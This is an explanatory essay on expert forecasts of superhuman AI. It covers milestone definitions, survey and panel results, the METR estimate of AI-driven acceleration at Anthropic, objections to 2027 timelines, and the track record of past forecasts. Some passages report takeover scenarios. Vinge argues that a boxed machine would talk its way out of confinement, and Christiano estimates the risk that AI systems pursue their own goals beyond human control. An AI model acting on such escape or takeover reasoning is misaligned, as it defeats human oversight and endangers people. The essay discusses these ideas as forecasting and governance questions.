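# Expert forecasts of superhuman AI and their effect on willingness to govern

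## What do researchers claim when they forecast superhuman AI?

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but mathematicians and computer scientists have speculated about it since the mid-twentieth century. Forecasting its arrival is now a small field that uses large surveys of researchers and mathematical models of AI progress. People in the field call a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive a "timeline". Several prominent forecasters now have timelines of only a few years.

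A government that expects superhuman AI soon has a reason to regulate its development now, but if it also believes that nobody can stop the technology, it may see little point in trying. A forecast's political effect therefore depends largely on which claims the forecaster made, and people often fail to distinguish them.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says that superhuman AI "is coming" could mean any of the following:

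- Superhuman AI is possible. No law of nature prevents a machine from outthinking people.
- It is likely. People will probably build it at some point.
- It will come by a certain date, or has a stated chance of doing so.
- It will come whatever people or governments choose. This is the inevitability claim.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. Engineers leave many possible things unbuilt because nobody wants to pay for them. A person can also think superhuman AI is nearly certain in the long run but have little idea when it will arrive. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, takes roughly this position. The group, which publishes some of the best-known timelines, expects people to build superintelligence eventually and thinks they might do so soon, but it does not name a year with confidence.

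The mistake of treating a forecast date as evidence of inevitability is easier to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. She has probably guessed that governments and companies will do little to prevent it. If so, her forecast is partly a prediction of what people will choose, so it can't show that their choices make no difference.

### The milestones

Forecasters also differ over what it is that is supposed to arrive. Five terms come up constantly:

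- AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions vary a lot. The AI Futures Project uses the word for something considerably stronger, the TED-AI described below.
- HLMI, or high-level machine intelligence, is the term in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of 2,778 AI researchers. It means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
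- SAR stands for superhuman AI researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than on the best human team in the world working without AI.
- TED-AI, or top-expert-dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Superintelligence, or ASI, has the broad meaning given at the start, under which a TED-AI already qualifies. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets a higher bar: the gap between the machine and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

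An SAR only needs to be good at AI research. Forecasters care about it because a company could use it to build better AI, and a TED-AI might follow quickly.

The choice of milestone can produce a disagreement where none exists. At the turn of 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, put even odds on the full automation of coding by mid-2032, and even odds on TED-AI by January 2035. Imagine two forecasters who share every one of Lifland's beliefs. A reporter asks one of them about automated coding and the other about AGI in the sense of TED-AI, and prints "2032" and "2035". Readers will conclude that the experts are two and a half years apart, when they agree about everything. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates, so the example is good only as an illustration.)

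Surveys can use the same initials for different milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, also uses HLMI, but to mean human-level machine intelligence. Machines reach this milestone when they beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is an easier target than every task.

Forecasts can differ widely with the wording of the question, even when the milestone is nearly the same. AI Impacts asked some of its respondents about HLMI and others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation, though one would expect similar answers because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of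 AI* (2024), the paper on the same survey, calls this gap of about 70 years surprising. A gap that size suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Both questions were about what machines could do, whether or not anyone had put them to work, so neither date is a forecast of mass unemployment.

### Reading the numbers

A timeline is best understood as a curve, F(t), that gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future date t. A probability by date, such as "10% by 2027", is one point on the curve. The median is the date at which F(t) reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to arrive by then as it is to arrive later or never.

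In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. A headline of "2032" would have been accurate but would have left out how uncertain Lifland was about the date. The forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that it would happen within about eighteen months, and the same chance that it would take longer than sixty years.

With a lopsided curve like this one, the single most likely year, or mode, can fall well before the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027*, their detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, in 2027 because that was their modal year. Their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. When the group published new forecasts some months later, the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old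 mode with the new medians, which made the shift to later dates look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

The survey median of 2047 for HLMI is the year in which an average of the respondents' forecasts reaches 50%. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which years the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how probable HLMI would be in 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Researchers do not agree on 2047, and the share whose own median falls before it may not be half.

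Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that they hold only if a stated assumption does. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Turning this into an unconditional forecast requires estimating the probability of a slowdown. With invented numbers, suppose that an SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%, so an SAR would probably not arrive in 2027, even though the view of the technology is the same.

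Readers often overlook these conditions. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It also asked a smaller group to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already existed, and then to estimate the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty. Quoting the 60% as the researchers' probability of superintelligence is a mistake, because the estimate assumes that HLMI already exists.

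Some timelines forecast events rather than capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists events that people have in mind, including a visible takeover by AI and a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is arguably the date that matters for regulation, and it could fall before or after any of the milestones above. Mowshowitz adds that timelines become longer if companies or governments act together to limit the pace of AI development.

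### Turing, Good and Vinge on control

Whether people could do anything about superhuman machines is as old a question as whether they could build them. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped to found computer science, wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing (1951) observed that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave no date for this and offered no remedy in the talk, but he compared the prospect to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Butler's characters responded to the threat by destroying every machine invented in the previous 300 years and banning most mechanical inventions, according to the summary in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*.

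Most later forecasts rely on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

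Good's paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso that later writers often cut from the quotation. The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good did not expect people to work out the method of control themselves, and that the machine would have to explain it. Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the matter, a remark that flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* reprints.

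Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among papers kept by Good's assistant, he wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He compared humanity to lemmings and made the inevitability claim, that people could not prevent the machines from taking over. His reason was international competition, not any new fact about computers.

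Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, had made much the same argument five years earlier, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never arrive, for instance if the brain was vastly more powerful than contemporary hardware and progress in computing levelled off. But "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, using "Singularity" for the upheaval that such an intelligence would set off. The support for this step from possibility to inevitability is again competition. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first, even if every government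 is terrified of the outcome.

Vinge thought prohibition was useless, and he had no more faith in technical controls. He argued that a machine locked away from the world but thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and that a machine with strict rules built into it would lose to rivals without them. But he thought people could still influence how superhuman AI began, because they had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He recommended more work on combining human minds with computers, while admitting that he could not say it was clearly safer.

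### Willingness to govern

Willingness to govern is the readiness of the public, experts and officials to support, adopt and enforce rules on AI development. It has three layers: the support people express in surveys, the priority voters and politicians give the issue when it competes with jobs, prices or war, and the rules governments actually adopt and enforce.

These can change independently. A large majority may favour strict rules in a poll without voting on that basis. A legislature may pass a law that few voters asked for, or pass a popular one and then give the regulator no staff. In an AI Impacts survey, 70% of the researchers who answered said society should prioritise AI safety research more, or much more, than it does now. Yet among those asked which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. Plenty of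 researchers evidently want more safety research without wanting slower progress, and neither answer shows whether they would campaign for a law.

There are two rival hypotheses about how forecasts affect this willingness. The first is that forecasts increase it, because a danger with a date attached seems close enough to act on. Lifland and colleagues plainly hope for this. They argue that if an SAR is coming in 2027, it is urgent to pause frontier AI development or to "pace" it, which means slowing it deliberately without necessarily stopping it. If governments took this advice, the forecast would be self-defeating, because publishing it would have helped prevent the event it predicted.

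The rival hypothesis is that forecasts make people resigned. Under this hypothesis, people who hear that superhuman AI is a few years off conclude that they can't control what happens, and that rules would be futile or would only give a competitor the lead. Good reasoned this way in 1998. The forecast could then become self-fulfilling, because the people able to slow the technology would have stopped trying.

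Forecasters' intentions do not determine which of these happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their scenario two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and said they hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a good future. A reader may still remember only the year in the title. Both hypotheses could also be true of different people, or of different parts of the same person's response. Someone who has given up on stopping superhuman AI may still tell a pollster that the government should regulate it strictly, and then vote based on other issues.

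## When do experts now expect superhuman AI, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts of superhuman AI, and of the milestones just short of it, range from 2027 to the next century. Part of this spread comes from real disagreement about the technology, and much of the rest comes from forecasters answering different questions at different times. The main evidence for the earliest dates came out only in November 2026, months after the most recent large panel gave its answers.

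### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined median date for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in its 2022 survey. The date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which may explain some of the shift, but a move of more than a decade in a year is another sign that many respondents had no settled view. The answers are now three years old, so they are more useful as a record of how opinion was moving than as a guide to what researchers think today.

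The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more recent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute published the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In that wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

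The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would exist before 2100. If it does, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure is conditional, so it does not mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall probabilities, roughly:

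- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The unconditional median falls somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other.)

LEAP also asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel was slowly moving towards expecting a bigger impact well before the autumn.

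### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project revises its timelines every few months and explains why. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update relied heavily on the evaluation group METR's measurements of "time horizons", the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Kokotajlo had previously thought that an AI would need a time horizon of three years to automate coding, but he lowered this to one year after a new model impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

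By August, timelines had shortened only slightly and confidence in them had risen somewhat, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, every forecaster in the group thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

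Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

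The published case for the doubling depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers can't check most of the remaining evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

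Lifland and colleagues got from these estimates to their new dates as follows:

1. They separated AI's contribution from everything else. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the change, AI alone is speeding up progress by about 1.7 times. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.)
2. They compared this with their own model. Even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November 2026. It was also five months ahead of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.
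3. They threw out the model runs that did not fit. In the runs that did reach 1.7 times by November 2026, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May 2026 as well made the date later, because it implied slower growth.
4. They checked the result against simpler methods, most of which extend a recent trend without allowing for any further speedup from automation.

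| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or judgment about which ideas to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |

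The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on data about the same company over the same year or so. An error in that data would make several of the dates wrong at once. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### Why a doubling implies a much larger speedup for researchers

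In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling might be enough to justify all this, though it may sound too small. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

AI companies improve their models by using more training compute and finding better algorithms. If algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier growth in capabilities, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor of (1 + s)/s for capabilities to grow twice as fast. That factor is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the earlier growth and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable.

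Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labor, so labor has to speed up by the square of the desired gain. Cotra assumes a gain of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty, which requires a labor speedup of four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speedup must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times faster. In informal polls, staff put the figure at about twelve.

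If this is right, the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965 has begun to operate, with people still in it.

### Objections to the 2027 forecast

METR's figures are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other developers. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Scripps News opened *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) without this qualification, claiming that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

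The lower figure for the whole industry fits an explanation that gives AI research assistants a much smaller part. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed it after METR's report, in a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced "reasoning" models, which it trained to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. So perhaps the same technique doubled each company's pace once, at different times. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's speedup. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It believes AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that belief.

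METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. He argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computing power to test their ideas, so Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more.

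Tadepalli cites a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 unexplained, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI, so on this number alone the objection weakens that estimate only modestly.

Tadepalli has more serious doubts about the labor speedup. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up frontier AI models. This assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so one forty-ninth of the staff would work at a seventh of the pace. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject this trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's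 compute, to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a labor speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

OpenAI's researchers were choosing between the newest AI and GPT-5.2, an older but still capable model, so their answers leave out whatever they had already gained from GPT-5.2. The speedup over working without AI must be higher than they reported if GPT-5.2 helped at all. Tadepalli expects a somewhat larger effect than the survey implies.

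Multiplying Tadepalli's two estimates, 1.24 and 1.12, gives about 1.4 times, well short of a doubling. This matches METR's figure for models from all developers, though that may be a coincidence. Anyone who accepts both of Tadepalli's arguments therefore has to find another cause for the remaining acceleration, such as the one nostalgebraist proposes, or conclude that Anthropic's progress has not really doubled.

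He also points to Google DeepMind, whose recent models have largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic on public benchmarks. Its reported results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like what METR describes at Anthropic. If AI assistance already decided who led the field, DeepMind would probably be falling behind. Tadepalli admits, however, that a company's released models can catch up while its unreleased ones stay behind.

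It is possible to reject the group's headline forecast and still expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was less surprised by METR's result than by how many people it surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate six weeks earlier of at least 1.5 times. On this view, some of November's sudden change came from forecasters catching up with evidence they already had.

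### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback and later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, having just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he gave three lectures in Toronto and a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He used several different time spans, and they go with different claims:

- Within three years, he sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can't stop them. If development goes on as fast as possible, he told the Toronto audience, the risk is "something like a coin flip". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes both remarks.
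- Within one year, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of a takeover over the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed without precautions. These figures come from the transcript in Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
- Within six to twelve months, he sees "meaningful" risk, in the words of the lecture, or "pretty severe" risk, in those of the interview. He gave no separate probability for the shorter end of this range.

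The one-in-three figure is the best one to compare with other timelines because it concerns only what AI will be able to do, while the takeover figures also depend on whether people can control such a system. One in three is close to the bottom of the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI, over a slightly shorter period. On the full-speed path, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a takeover risk above 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that he expects a takeover within the year in more than 30% of cases where superintelligence arrives.

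Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% at most, and described mass death as reasonably likely if one happened. In the subheading, Wells attributes to him the stronger claim that AI "will probably kill most of us".

### Why the dates differ

The simplest cause of the disagreement is timing. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, and the AI Impacts survey is older than both. Nobody knows how much the LEAP panel's forecasts would change if the institute asked again. Its members had changed their view of AI's impact only slightly over the previous nine months, even though progress was already approaching the levels in their short-term forecasts. They expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours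 by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

Different definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. An SAR needs only one skill and can exist inside one company, at any price the company will pay, whereas AGI in LEAP's sense must be on sale, affordable and competent in every desk job.

But definitions can't explain the gap over TED-AI, where the two groups really do disagree, or did before November. A TED-AI has to beat the top experts, while LEAP's AGI has to beat only the 90th percentile. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the more demanding capability a 35–65% chance before 2028, and LEAP's experts give the less demanding one about 20% by 2039. LEAP's rules on price and availability might add a few years to its experts' forecasts, but hardly a decade.

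Forecasts also depend on who makes them. The AI Futures Project is a small group that studies AI timelines for a living, and people who expect superhuman AI soon have more reason to take up that work. Its members have also looked at the evidence more closely than a typical economist on a panel, so their earlier dates could reflect selection, knowledge or both. Company leaders have better access to unreleased models and an interest in sounding confident. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous eighteen months, which is a reason not to discount such forecasts as salesmanship. Generalists do not seem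 more cautious than experts about the long run, at least on LEAP, where the superforecasters' date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'.

The forecasts also depend on how the questions are worded. LEAP asked whether and when more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI existed, rather than asking directly when it would exist. A forecaster who expects experts to argue for years over whether AGI exists should give a later date than the one on which she expects the technology. The published results also contain two definitions of AGI. The main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work. The heading above the results gives 2050 as the median forecast without saying that this assumes AGI arrives before 2100.

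Wording may even have affected the evidence behind the 2027 forecast. Anthropic's staff reported their speedups as multiples, by choosing emoji in informal Slack polls. Tadepalli bets that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would not say it makes them 1,100% more productive, although the two statements are equivalent. OpenAI asked what researchers would give up and got a far smaller number, probably in part because the question was different.

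The hardest disagreement to settle is about what happens after AI automates AI research. Many forecasters with short timelines expect a superhuman AI researcher to build generally superhuman AI soon after. Those with long timelines often doubt this, because a system that excels at AI research may still lack data on medicine, management or diplomacy, and collecting it could take years. Tadepalli thinks such a bottleneck is plausible but is undecided. He notes that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects progress to stall after that. Christiano disagrees with the skeptics, and told Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still become too capable for people to compete with or control.

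Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages to see which ones the new evidence supports. Better AI provides more research labor, more labor produces more research effort overall, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure of the second, because researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments. Since progress has already doubled without hitting that limit, he rules out the strongest versions of the worry, but he thinks the limit could still slow progress later.

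He assumes that more labor caused the doubling while compute grew at its old rate. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's experimental compute grew faster than usual, the doubling is weaker evidence that more labor can have this effect without faster compute growth. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its experimental compute figures.

Davidson now expects the automation of AI research considerably sooner than before, but thinks whether there will be an intelligence explosion "could go either way". A simple model of his, which the AI Futures Project lists among its methods, gives superintelligence in about a year only if such an explosion happens. Even without one, he expects automating AI research to make AI progress two to three times faster, which he thinks is already more than people can handle.

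## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People who distrust AI forecasts usually have one of two complaints. Some point out that researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s and have always been too early. If they are right, 2027 is probably much too soon for superhuman AI. Others say AI keeps improving faster than experts expect, in which case LEAP's 2050 is probably too late. Each complaint fits part of the record. The forecasts that proved too early were mostly about human-level AI, while those that proved too late were mostly about narrower skills in the past few years.

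### Famous failures

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". No machine could do this by 1985. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997, as the website Boys Who Cried AI records.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, so it is weaker evidence than Simon's own words. But in 1967 he had made a similar, vaguer forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within "a generation" (*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*).

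Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in short supply, and they use AI as an aid. Hinton's advice was clearly bad, but the shortage does not show whether his forecast of the technology was also bad, because radiologists could be in short supply even if AI read scans better than they do.

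Lists of failed AI forecasts can't show how often forecasts fail, because people compile them only from failures. This weakens an argument that Muehlhauser (2016) came across while studying old forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, that a field with so much past hype is probably overhyped now. Simon and Minsky were probably never typical of AI researchers. The computer scientist Donald Michie polled 63 researchers in the early 1970s, and they were not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, though the comparison is rough because Michie apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years. People who announce a date in public also tend to give earlier ones than similar people who answer a survey, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes.

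### Sixty years of predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looks beyond the famous cases, using a collection of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the experts' dates were common.

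The two researchers also tested two old jokes about the field. The joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying turned out to be false, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. There was more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, as 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future.

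A spreadsheet error produced their best-known finding, that experts and non-experts favored this range about equally (21 of 62 against 13 of 33), which had seemed to show that expertise added nothing. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The 62 "experts" were predictions labeled "expert authority", which recorded how the predictor had reached the date, not who the predictor was. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the mistake.

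When Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by profession, the groups no longer looked alike. The share who put AI 10 to 25 years away was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of that last group expected it to take more than 75 years. The samples were tiny, but the results are consistent with the suspicion that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

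Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and suggested that the rest probably suffered from the same errors. But some of the remaining predictions could still be right. If people in every decade predict AI in twenty years, those who do so twenty years before it arrives will be correct. The resemblance suggests that the predictors used little information, which is a reason to give their dates little weight, but not to expect AI later than they did.

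The error doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument. Experts tend to become reliable when they quickly find out whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI don't get that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala recommended breaking the problem into parts that can be checked along the way.

### Surprises since 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace's survey asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 specific milestones. Seven years later, Scott Alexander, a blogger who went on to co-write *AI 2027*, graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, which he admits is subjective, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue, about what one would hope for from unbiased forecasters.

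Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly new respondents. This time nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five milestones that respondents had placed four to ten years away. Respondents also expected AI to reach championship level at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. Over the six years between surveys, the typical predicted date became three years later. It should not have changed if the researchers had learned nothing new, and it would have become six years later if they always gave the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group's accuracy was partly luck.

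The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a stricter test, because its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave explicit probabilities and had incentives to be accurate. One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The probabilities below come from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

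| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

One result can't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since events with that probability happen about one time in 43. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they aren't independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly.

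General caution about technology does not explain the misses on AI either, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual members did better than simply extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend either.

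### People who expected fast progress

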